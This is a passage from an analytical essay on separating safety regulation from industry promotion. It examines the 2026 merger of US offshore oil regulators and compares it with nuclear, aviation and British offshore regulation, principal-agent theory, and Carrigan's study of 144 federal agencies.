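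MMA lost its first leader within two months. Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that the acting director, Matt Giacona, would leave on 4 September for Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well. Mike Olsen, who had held several posts in the department, replaced him. The move raises the question of a conflict of interest, but it does not show that Giacona favoured Halliburton, and Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about the industry, praised his leadership. Keeping the bureaus separate would not have prevented such a conflict, but as head of BOEM alone, Giacona would not have been in charge of safety on the wells where Halliburton works.

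### The bills that could have prevented the merger

Burgum could merge the bureaus with one signature because a 1950 reorganisation plan transferred the powers of the department's agencies to the secretary, who may reassign them in any way the law does not forbid. Watt had used the same authority to create MMS, and Salazar had used it to divide the agency.

Salazar had asked Congress in May 2010 for a law setting out the agency's structure and duties. Hogue describes six bills from that Congress that would have reorganised MMS:

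| Sponsor | Proposal | Progress by November 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Rahall | Three bodies for leasing, safety and revenue, on land and offshore | Passed the House on 30 July |
| Sen. Bingaman | An instruction to the secretary to create three bodies | Approved by committee on 30 June |
| Sen. McConnell, Republican leader | Bingaman's provisions, in a larger bill | Awaiting Senate action |
| Sen. Reid, Democratic leader | Bingaman's provisions, in a larger bill | Awaiting Senate action |
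| Rep. Issa | MMS intact, outside the department | None |
| Rep. Buchanan | One agency with three offices | None |

All six died when that Congress ended in January 2011. Senate leaders of both parties had adopted the same plan for the regulator, so disagreement over its structure is unlikely to have kept the plan from passing. Once Salazar had acted on his own, Congress had less reason to hurry. Hogue pointed out in November 2010 that leaving the matter to the secretary would let future administrations reorganise the work to suit their own priorities.

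### What would have made the split last?

Congress had several ways to protect the split, and they differ in how easily a later government could get around them.

| Protection | How a later government could get around it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secretarial order | The secretary signs another order | The 2011 split |
| Statute creating separate bodies | The secretary reorganises around them | The Special Trustee for American Indians |
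| Statute that also bars reorganisation | Congress changes the law | The federal disaster agency, since 2006 |
| Ban on spending money to reorganise | Congress fails to renew the ban | The Department of Homeland Security, from 2007 |
| Fixed term for the director | The president waits for the term to end | The spill commission's proposal |
| Separate funding | Congress redirects or cuts the money | Offshore inspection fees |

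A statute that named the two bureaus and assigned their duties would have blocked Order 3451, because a secretary cannot reorganise in ways the law forbids. Bingaman's version was weaker because it required the secretary to remove conflicts "to the maximum extent practicable", which was open to dispute.

A fixed term protects a director only if the post cannot easily be abolished, so it would have needed a statute too. The length of the term would also have mattered. If six-year terms had run without a gap from October 2011, the director in July 2026 would have been a Biden appointee with more than three years left. With five-year terms, the director's term would have ended in October 2026. Even a six-year term would have helped only if the courts upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss the director.

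Separate funding has mattered more since the merger, because Burgum could combine the bureaus but not their accounts. The department asked Congress for permission to transfer the money. The House Appropriations Committee's June 2026 bill still funded BOEM and BSEE separately and gave them about $227 million before rent and fees, compared with the $151 million the administration wanted for MMA. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) reports that each chamber also passed a stopgap bill during the summer to continue 2026 funding into December on mostly the same terms.

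But a regulator with separate money may not be free to spend it on safety. The same House bill would require at least half of the inspection fees that BSEE spends to go toward increasing capacity and speeding up offshore development, including the review of drilling permits. The administration proposed the same condition for MMA.

A law would also have made the split harder to undo if it proved to be a mistake, which is a real drawback because the evidence that the split made drilling safer is weak. But a law would have forced the administration to defend the merger in Congress before carrying it out. Instead, four members of the minority party asked GAO for a review two days before the secretary signed.

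## What happened when nuclear power, aviation and British offshore oil separated the two jobs?

The American offshore split lasted less than 15 years, and too much else changed in that time to isolate its effect. Other separations have lasted longer or gone further. The United States divided its nuclear agency in 1974 and took the duty to promote aviation away from the FAA in 1996. Britain moved offshore safety out of its energy department in 1991, and Japan took nuclear safety away from its economy ministry in 2012. Oversight became tougher in Britain and Japan, but both countries had just had a disaster, which may also explain the change. The FAA and the American nuclear regulator both later faced serious accusations of deferring to a company they oversaw.

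### US nuclear power

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both "to encourage widespread participation" in nuclear power and to protect the public, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulates the industry. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history that favours nuclear expansion, quotes a commissioner who feared in 1955 that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

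The next year the AEC considered Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned for a site about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The AEC's chairman had already promised to appear at the groundbreaking, and the AEC granted the construction permit. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped. The chairman's promise suggests a conflict of mission more strongly than anything investigators found in MMS's permits for the Macondo well.

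In 1961 the staff of Congress's atomic energy committee considered a separate safety agency and thought the workload did not yet justify one. According to Hogue, they also objected that engineers in two agencies would find it harder to consult each other informally, and that scarce experts might not want to work for an agency that developed nothing. They warned that an agency responsible only for safety "might come to disregard other considerations". President Trump made much the same complaint about the NRC in 2025.

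By 1963, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had put its regulators in a separate part of the agency, the weakest form of structural separation. Utilities then began ordering reactors in large numbers. The licensing and inspection workload grew sixfold while the regulatory staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities thought the AEC was too slow, while critics thought it was too lenient.

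Congress split the agency because the public had come to distrust a regulator that also promoted its industry, and because it wanted to gather scattered energy research in one place during the energy crisis. No accident triggered the split. President Ford signed the law in October 1974, and two new agencies opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. A development agency took over research and promotion, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC's commissioners had fixed terms and answered to no department, which put it on the fifth and highest rung.

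### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. It quoted an NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". If a safety problem affected several plants, the staff could label it "generic" and finish licensing each plant without solving it.

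The split moved about 1,970 of the AEC's regulatory staff into a new agency rather than replacing them. Four of its first five commissioners had also worked at the AEC (Geiger, *The transformation of the NRC*, 2026).

The NRC became stricter after the accident. It began stationing two inspectors at every plant and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. But it had been just as separate from the promoters before the accident, so separation cannot explain the change.

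By the 1990s the NRC had critics on both sides. In a 1994 study that utilities commissioned, 41% of the plant employees surveyed said the NRC had retaliated when they did not do what it asked. In 1997 congressional auditors accused it of tolerating declining performance at some plants. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it based its oversight on measured risk. In 2000 the NRC introduced an inspection system that graded problems by their importance for safety, and both the industry and a prominent former critic praised it. Political pressure therefore does not always make a regulator worse, but Domenici's threat shows that a legally independent agency still depends on Congress for money.

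The most disputed episode in the NRC's record began in August 2001, when it asked the owners of certain reactors to check by the end of the year for cracks in nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. The operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wanted to keep the plant running until the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February. In March inspectors found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the vessel's six-inch steel cap, CBS News reported. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

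The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the operator, and pointed out that one of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied for all the commissioners that the conclusion was wrong. The NRC's experts had all agreed that the cracks posed no significant danger for another six weeks or so, and inspections later found the cracks about as bad as the experts had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion.

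That is a fair defence of the experts but a weaker defence of the agency. GAO found that the NRC's process for deciding on the delay "lacked credibility", and the NRC had documented the decision so poorly that GAO's engineering consultants could not judge whether it was reasonable. The financial motive remains unproven. Even so, an agency with no duty to promote nuclear power had given itself a goal that could conflict with safety.

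### The NRC's turn towards "enabling" nuclear power

In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress directed the NRC to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a new mission statement that includes "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. An agency responsible only for safety could accept both, because it could avoid unnecessary limits and still do its job even if no company ever applied for a licence.

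President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), went further. It says the NRC's mission must include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" and attributes this to Congress, although the passage it quotes from the act does not mention facilitating anything. It also requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations with national goals in mind, including an increase in nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. This comes close to restoring the AEC's dual mandate, because NRC officials could now be said to have failed at part of their job if the industry does not grow.

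According to the order, the NRC had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost. Only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. But utilities had begun ordering fewer reactors even before Three Mile Island, and Longstreth and colleagues blame cheap gas and the Fukushima accident for ending the revival of the 2000s. Under the NRC, existing plants went from running a little over 60% of the time in the 1980s to more than 90% by 2000, though the utilities deserve most of the credit.

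The NRC is still a separate agency, but it has lost much of its independence. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first time a president had removed a sitting commissioner. The Supreme Court has since affirmed that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies. An executive order also gave the White House the power to review the NRC's draft rules. More than 500 of the agency's roughly 2,800 employees left during 2025, including many of its most senior technical experts. The fifth rung is meant to prevent anyone in the executive from settling a clash between growth and safety, but a president can now do so by dismissing commissioners.

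Licensing has become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman since January 2026, says that enabling nuclear power is "not a shortcut". Longstreth and colleagues welcome the speed but warn that a start-up close to bankruptcy has reason to attempt a risky demonstration, which makes a rigorous regulator more important.

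Two changes in late 2026 affect who checks the nuclear industry's safety claims. The first is an October rule that lets companies support their applications with evidence from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has tested (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data*, 2026). The rule restores some of the cooperation that the committee staff of 1961 feared losing, and applicants must still prove that they meet the NRC's requirements. But the Energy Department is trying to get these reactors built, and the NRC's duty to check the evidence may not be a sufficient safeguard. The Fish and Wildlife Service also had its own duty to check when it agreed with MMS that drilling posed little risk.

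In November the NRC limited the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to new or especially important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee would still review a design as new as Fermi 1 was. Longstreth and colleagues had recommended much the same change because reviews of familiar designs took up the experts' time.

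### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, was supposed to double-check NISA's work. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

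Japan had already promised to keep the two jobs apart when it joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty that nearly every country with nuclear plants has joined. The treaty requires "an effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It does not define "effective", and it relies on countries to review one another's reports instead of imposing penalties. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged NISA to be effectively independent of the agency that ran energy policy, even though both were part of METI, but suggested that Japanese law could make this clearer.

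The Japanese parliament set up a ten-member inquiry, which held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The inquiry blamed the disaster on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that owned the plant. It traced the root causes to organisations and regulatory systems rather than the competence of any individual, according to the summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*. The regulators and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami could cut off the plant's backup power. The inquiry called their relationship regulatory capture, in which "the oversight of the industry by regulators effectively ceases", as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2012).

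NISA had also missed a chance to copy the NRC, a regulator separate from promotion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for explosions and fires that could disable much of a site. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to Japanese companies. The inquiry thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so.

However, capture had spread beyond METI. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside METI and had no duty to promote anything, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power. It decided that they did not need to, and asked the companies to help write the justification. Housing NISA in METI probably made capture easier, but moving NISA to the Cabinet Office might not have prevented capture.

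Parliament replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry, but five commissioners with fixed terms make its decisions and the minister cannot overrule them. It therefore belongs on the fifth rung.

The NRA has been far stricter than NISA. Its 2013 standards forced companies to add tsunami defences and backup power to existing plants before restarting them. By the end of 2025 only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident were back in service, though lawsuits, local opposition and the cost of upgrades also kept reactors shut. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security failures, and the ban lasted more than two and a half years. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 unit,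 a decision NISA seems unlikely to have made in the 2000s.

Even so, the government returned an important decision to METI in 2023 without changing the NRA's structure. It moved the limit on how long reactors may operate from the nuclear safety law to an electricity law that METI administers. The change lets some reactors run for more than 60 years. The NRA's commissioners accepted the plan by four votes to one. They considered the limit a matter of energy policy, and the NRA must still approve the safety of each ageing reactor.

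### US aviation after ValuJet

On 11 May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, put part of the blame on the FAA. After an earlier fire, the board had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors in such holds, but the FAA had declined because it thought the cost outweighed the benefit. After the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña assured the public that ValuJet was safe. In June 1996 he asked Congress to make safety the FAA's primary mission.

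Congress did so in October, but without separating the two jobs. The FAA kept the same staff and functions, and the lawmakers who wrote the final text explained that they mainly wanted to correct a public perception of conflict. They also left some promotional language in place. The law still requires the FAA's administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", although it now also identifies safety as the highest priority in air commerce.

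Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software that Boeing had added to the plane repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane, a practice called delegation. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA did not know enough about the software to judge it properly, and found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA.

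In a 2020 report, the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request, once over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and once over the Boeing 787's lightning protection. Neither decision caused the MAX crashes, but investigators who examined the Macondo permits found no case this direct at MMS. After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a software fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

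The FAA's old promotional duty can hardly explain this, because Congress had removed most of it 22 years earlier. Boeing knew far more about its planes than the FAA did, and Congress had repeatedly encouraged the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law passed three weeks before the first crash. In 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Department defended delegation as effective and said the FAA could not do without it. Even if the committee was right, an agency that needs a company's engineers may still trust them too readily.

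In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's control over the certification work it delegates to manufacturers. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, the FAA limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build each month. Michael Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off".

Flying on American airlines became much safer after 1996. They had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. But much of the improvement came from better technology and from a programme in which airlines, manufacturers and the FAA shared safety data and agreed on fixes. That programme depended on the FAA cooperating closely with the industry, which was also the problem with its oversight of Boeing.

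The FAA still has a full dual mandate in commercial spaceflight. Its Office of Commercial Space Transportation licenses private rocket launches and must by law "encourage, facilitate, and promote" them. Congress has barred the office until 2028 from making most rules to protect the people on board. The office can still regulate to protect people on the ground, and through 2024 no launch it licensed had killed a bystander. But launches were rare for most of that time, so this record is weak evidence that one agency can safely do both jobs.

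### British offshore oil after Piper Alpha

The closest comparison with MMS is Britain's Department of Energy, which both licensed oil companies to operate in the North Sea and inspected their platforms. In 1980 a government committee under J. H. Burgoyne considered giving the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. Most of the committee preferred to leave inspections with the department, but two members dissented.

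On 6 July 1988, the night shift on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked from the pump, and the resulting explosions and fire killed 167 people. A department inspector had visited the platform the previous month and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, considered such inspections too superficial to test how well a company managed safety. He also found that the department had been short of inspectors for years. Twenty years later, MMS also had superficial inspections and too few inspectors.

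Cullen recommended in 1990 that the HSE take over offshore safety, largely because it had more experience with major industrial hazards. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations and made the transfer in April 1991. This moved safety to an agency under a different department, the fourth rung, whereas the later American split left leasing and safety under one assistant secretary. The HSE was also founded by statute, so a minister could not abolish it just by signing an order.

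Cullen's other main reform was the safety case, a document in which a company identifies an installation's major hazards and shows that it has controlled them. The regulator has to accept the safety case before the installation can operate, so the company must make a convincing argument instead of leaving an inspector with a checklist to find broken rules. The American rule on safety management systems includes part of this approach, but the regulator does not have to accept a full safety case before drilling begins.

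Britain has had no disaster like Piper Alpha since, and serious oil and gas leaks have become much less common. After the Macondo blowout, a House of Commons committee judged the British system better than the US system that governed the Deepwater Horizon. Before the United States split MMS, offshore workers died at a much higher rate in US waters than in European waters.

Separation may not explain this improvement. The new regulator and the safety case were introduced at almost the same time, when companies had just seen how much damage a fire could do. Norway had one directorate for both resource management and safety until 2004, yet from the 1980s it too made companies responsible for proving that they had safety under control. This weakly suggests that the method of regulation mattered at least as much as the regulator's place in government.

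The HSE has had its own failures. When it inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. Companies had let their platforms deteriorate for years under a fully separate regulator. But the HSE published these findings, even though they embarrassed both the industry and itself. A department that was also trying to attract companies to an ageing oilfield would have had less reason to publish them.

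After Macondo, a 2013 European Union directive required most member states with offshore drilling to keep safety regulation independent of licensing and revenue collection. Britain kept this separation after leaving the EU, although its energy department still regulates the industry's environmental effects. The British separation has lasted 35 years, more than twice as long as the American one did.

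### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Trigger | Separation reached | Later evidence in favour | Later evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1974 | Public distrust and an energy crisis | Rung 5, though presidents can now dismiss commissioners | Strict oversight after 1979 | Three Mile Island findings, Davis-Besse |
| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | Fukushima | Rung 5 | Tough standards, a refused restart | METI regained control of reactor lifetimes |
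| US aviation, 1996 | ValuJet crash | None; Congress removed most of the duty to promote | Far fewer fatal airline crashes | Deference to Boeing on the 737 MAX |
| British offshore oil, 1991 | Piper Alpha | Rung 4 | Safety cases, fewer serious leaks | Poor maintenance in the 2000s |

Disasters seem to change regulators more than separation does. American nuclear power is the only case in which separation and disaster came at different times. The NRC became separate in 1975 without a disaster, and four years later investigators found that its priorities were much the same as the AEC's. After Three Mile Island it became much stricter without any further separation. This is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that separation alone produced the improvements in Britain and Japan.

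Separation may do more to preserve strict oversight than to create it. The companies and ministries that want growth remain after the memory of a disaster fades. The NRA could still refuse a restart 13 years after Fukushima, even though the government was eager to reopen plants. But the protection is limited, since Japan moved one decision back to METI and Trump changed the NRC's direction while leaving it a separate agency.

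Taking away an agency's promotional duty or moving the agency to another department also doesn't give it staff who know enough to tell when a company is wrong. The FAA needed Boeing's engineers, and MMS had needed the oil companies' expertise in much the same way.

None of the four regulators clearly became more lenient because of the separation. The strongest complaint against separation is the slow licensing of American reactors, but the weak market for new plants accounts for much of that. However, most of these governments acted just after a regulator had failed badly, when some improvement was likely whatever they did. The four cases also include only governments that chose to separate the jobs. Carrigan describes a case in which Congress kept them together, leaving bank supervision with the Federal Reserve after the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's leaders argued that contact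 with banks helped it set monetary policy.

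## Do agencies with two missions perform worse in general?

On average they do, at least in the United States. In a comparison of 144 federal agencies, regulators that also had other work scored about 9 points lower out of 100 than the rest. But the scores came from the president's own budget office, and they do not show that splitting these regulators would have improved their performance. Economists have a convincing explanation of how work with visible results can draw effort away from safety, although the scores do not show that combining missions harms regulation more than other work.

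### Why effort goes to the task that shows results

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. This encourages teachers to spend less of their limited time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test does not measure.

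In their model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured results. Suppose the employer can measure task 1, with some random error, but cannot measure task 2 at all. If the worker does some of both, the best bonus rate is

a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much more tiring one task becomes as the worker does more of the other. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the size of the measurement error. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive, so the more the employer values task 2, the smaller the bonus for task 1 should be. If task 2 is essential, the best bonus for task 1 may be zero, even if the employer can measure task 1 perfectly.

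Employers can also divide the tasks between two people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one worker should then get the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses, and a colleague should get the rest, with weaker bonuses and a lighter workload. This is a good theoretical argument for taking safety away from an agency that sells leases, because sales revenue is easy to measure and accidents prevented are not. But they warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can regroup tasks. For example, a factory worker cannot concentrate on speed and leave quality to someone else. This part of the model also leaves out cases where doing one task makes another easier.

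*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work hard partly to improve their job prospects. Giving an agency several missions weakens this incentive because, as Carrigan explains, outsiders then find it harder to tell an official's talent from luck. The problem is worse if the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are not sure which ones the agency is pursuing. Chris Oynes of MMS received a presidential award the year after a lucrative lease auction, but an official would probably not receive a similar award for preventing a blowout.

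Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions. Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) starts from the observation that every federal agency has several goals. Its main claim, as quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), is that agencies "systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure" when those goals conflict with more measurable ones. Success on the hard-to-measure goals brings few rewards because little information about them exists. The US Forest Service, for example, has to protect wildlife and produce timber. According to Carrigan, observers found that it favoured timber and reinforced that preference through its hiring and training.

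Instead of splitting an agency, lawmakers can have a second agency check the goal that the first neglects. The Fish and Wildlife Service does this for endangered species, although it missed the flaws in MMS's reviews. Splitting an agency also does not make safety easier to measure. Even at BSEE, inspectors had a reason to favor whatever work their managers counted.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency has 100 units of effort to divide between leasing seabed and keeping rigs safe. Each unit spent on leasing brings in $1 million a year, which appears in the agency's quarterly reports. A disaster costs $800 million. The chance of one in any year is 50% divided by the number of units spent on safety, so with 10 units it is 5%, or about one disaster every 20 years.

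The best division is 80 units for leasing and 20 for safety. Leasing then brings in $80 million a year. The yearly chance of a disaster falls to 2.5%, so the average loss is $20 million a year and the net return is $60 million.

Suppose that one director runs both jobs and expects to stay for four years. With only 10 units of effort on safety, the director has about an 81% chance of leaving before any disaster happens. Doubling the safety effort would raise that chance to about 90%, but would cut leasing revenue by $2.5 million every quarter. If the director therefore gives disasters only a quarter of their true weight, the agency will spend 90 units on leasing and 10 on safety. Leasing then brings in $90 million a year and disasters cost an average of $40 million, for a net of $50 million. The combined agency looks better in most years because disasters are rare, but its long-run average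 is worse.

A legislature could prevent this by giving 80 units to a leasing office and 20 to a separate safety office. The split would gain $10 million a year if coordination between the two offices took no resources. But if they used more than 10 units, worth $10 million, on meetings, duplicate paperwork and waiting for each other, the split would lose money.

The break-even point depends heavily on how biased the director is:

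| Weight the director gives to disasters | Units spent on safety | Average years between disasters | Net result per year | Coordination cost at which splitting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 | 40 | $60 million | $0 |
| Half | 14.1 | 28 | $57.6 million | $2.4 million |
| A quarter | 10 | 20 | $50 million | $10 million |
| A tenth | 6.3 | 13 | $30.4 million | $29.6 million |

A mild bias is hardly worth a reorganisation, though a severe one can justify an expensive split. Even when a director gives disasters half their proper weight, the loss is only $2.4 million a year, because the first cuts to safety do little harm.

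Poor coordination after a split can also deprive the safety staff of knowledge. Suppose they no longer hear what the leasing staff know about the seabed, and the yearly chance of a disaster is 3.75% instead of 2.5%. The average loss rises to $30 million, which cancels the gain from splitting. Disasters would still be rarer than under the combined agency, so a government that put a higher value on avoiding them might split the agency anyway.

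The example also assumes that the legislature wants 20 units spent on safety. If it gives the safety office only 10, the split achieves nothing and any effort spent coordinating the two offices is wasted. That could well have happened before 2010, when Congress paid little attention to offshore safety.

### The ratings of 144 agencies

Carrigan tested whether regulators with other missions do worse, using data from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ran under President George W. Bush. From 2002 to 2008, OMB's examiners graded nearly every federal programme on its purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, a rating from 0 to 100 of how far a programme had met its goals. Each agency's score was the average of its programmes' scores, weighted by funding.

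Carrigan sorted 1,062 programmes into 144 agencies. An agency counted as a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

| Type of agency | Number | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both kinds | 38 | 47.9 |

The 106 agencies that did not mix the two kinds averaged 56.9, about 9 points more than those that did. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. The data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 2 to 16 points. The groups also overlap a great deal. Mixed agencies scored from 2.5 to 86.8, and if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen mixed agency would outscore a randomly chosen unmixed one about 37% of the time.

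Mixed agencies might have scored badly for some other reason, such as a smaller budget, so Carrigan estimated this equation:

Score = constant + b × mixed + controls + error

"Mixed" is 1 for an agency with both kinds of programme and 0 for any other, so *b* is the gap in scores between the two groups after the controls. With controls for funding and for experts' ratings of how conservative the agency was, *b* was −9.5, with a standard error of 3.6. Carrigan then compared agencies within the same department, which removes the effect of anything they share, such as senior leaders. The gap was again 9.5 points, with a standard error of 4.1. The gap is therefore fairly robust, but the first version of the equation explains only 11% of the variation in scores.

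In the mixed agencies, regulatory programmes had an average rating of 49.0 and other programmes 48.2, which is practically the same. If these agencies had been neglecting regulation in favour of their other work, we would expect their regulatory programmes to score lower. Carrigan takes this as evidence against the common view that such regulators sacrifice safety oversight.

That conclusion is too strong for safety work, because seven years of ratings will often miss a disaster that happens once in 20 years. The combined agency in the worked example would have about a 70% chance of avoiding one for seven years. Its leasing figures would also be higher than a better-run agency's, so an examiner might well rate it higher. The ratings are more informative about regulators whose failures show up every year.

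Carrigan also asked whether combining any two kinds of work does harm, or whether the problem is specific to regulation. Of six other kinds of programme, only services that federal employees provide directly had a clear negative effect when agencies combined them with other work. Carrigan concludes that combining missions is particularly difficult for regulators. But the estimates for agencies that combined other work with loans or formula-based grants were −7.7 and −7.1, not far from the −9.5 for regulators. Because those two estimates were less precise, the data do not establish that mixed missions harm regulators more than they harm these agencies.

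### Can the ratings be trusted?

OMB worked for the president, and its ratings had a political slant. Carrigan found that a conservative agency scored about 11 points higher than a liberal one when the two were about as far apart politically as the Interior and Labor departments. That difference is larger than the gap associated with mixed missions. The slant does not explain that gap, since Carrigan controlled for it, but it raises doubts about what the scores measure. But agencies took part in the grading and could appeal, and random mistakes by examiners would make a gap between the groups harder to detect, not create one.

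A harder problem is that governments do not assign missions at random. Congress may combine two jobs because they are hard to separate, and such jobs may go badly whether or not one agency does both. Comparing agencies within a department removes only part of this problem. Carrigan also considers the opposite bias, which would arise if governments broke up the worst combined agencies and left only the better ones to be rated. The true harm from mixing missions would then be larger than 9.5 points. Both biases are plausible, and the data cannot show which is stronger. Carrigan also did not compare the same agency's scores before and after a split.

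The comparison group is also poorly suited to judging whether to separate a regulator, because 95 of the 106 unmixed agencies do not regulate anything. The 11 that only regulate are a more useful comparison. They scored about 15 points higher than the mixed agencies, but because there are so few of them, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 30 points.

Most importantly, Carrigan's category is much broader than agencies with a dual mandate. It includes any regulator that also runs a non-regulatory programme, such as research, whether or not that programme promotes the regulated industry. The average penalty across this group may be higher or lower than the penalty for an agency that both sells leases and inspects rigs.

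### Do mixed missions confuse staff?

When an agency with two missions performs poorly, scholars of public administration often blame "goal ambiguity", meaning staff are unsure what the agency wants from them. Carrigan cites the Social Security Administration, whose employees were used to helping people claim benefits. Then Congress told them to judge who was disabled enough to receive payments, and the new job nearly tore the agency apart.

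Carrigan measured ambiguity using the share of an agency's staff who strongly agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities" in government surveys from 2006 and 2008, each with more than 200,000 responses. Asking staff directly has an advantage over the approach in earlier studies, where researchers themselves judged how vague an agency's goals were.

In mixed agencies, 29.1% of staff strongly agreed, compared with 32.3% elsewhere, a statistically significant but small difference. Agencies scored about 4 points higher for every additional 7 percentage points of staff who strongly agreed. But when Carrigan added the survey answers to the equation, the gap between mixed agencies and others fell only from 9.5 points to 8.2, so confusion about goals accounts for about a seventh of it. When Carrigan compared agencies within the same department, the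 survey answers explained almost none of the gap, which was still 9.5 points.

The survey may be a crude measure, because Carrigan's question captures only goal ambiguity and not the tendency to favour measurable work, which is a separate problem. An inspector can know exactly how rig inspections relate to the agency's goals and still have too little time to do them properly. Similarly, when a director favours leasing, the staff may understand that priority perfectly well.

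A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018), again covers a broad set of federal agencies. It finds that those with more programmes perform worse, and it offers a more specific explanation. The main reason is that an agency with many programmes is more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in that position are less sure of their agency's priorities.

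This finding matters more for dual mandates than the average gap does. A regulator that also funds unrelated research may face little risk, but one that wants an oil company to bid for leases and also inspects its rigs has the conflict Carrigan describes. Even so, Carrigan warns against assuming that separation is the answer. Dividing the missions inside an agency can cause coordination failures, and ranking them can lead staff to neglect the lowest-ranked one.

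### Why joining the jobs can still be better

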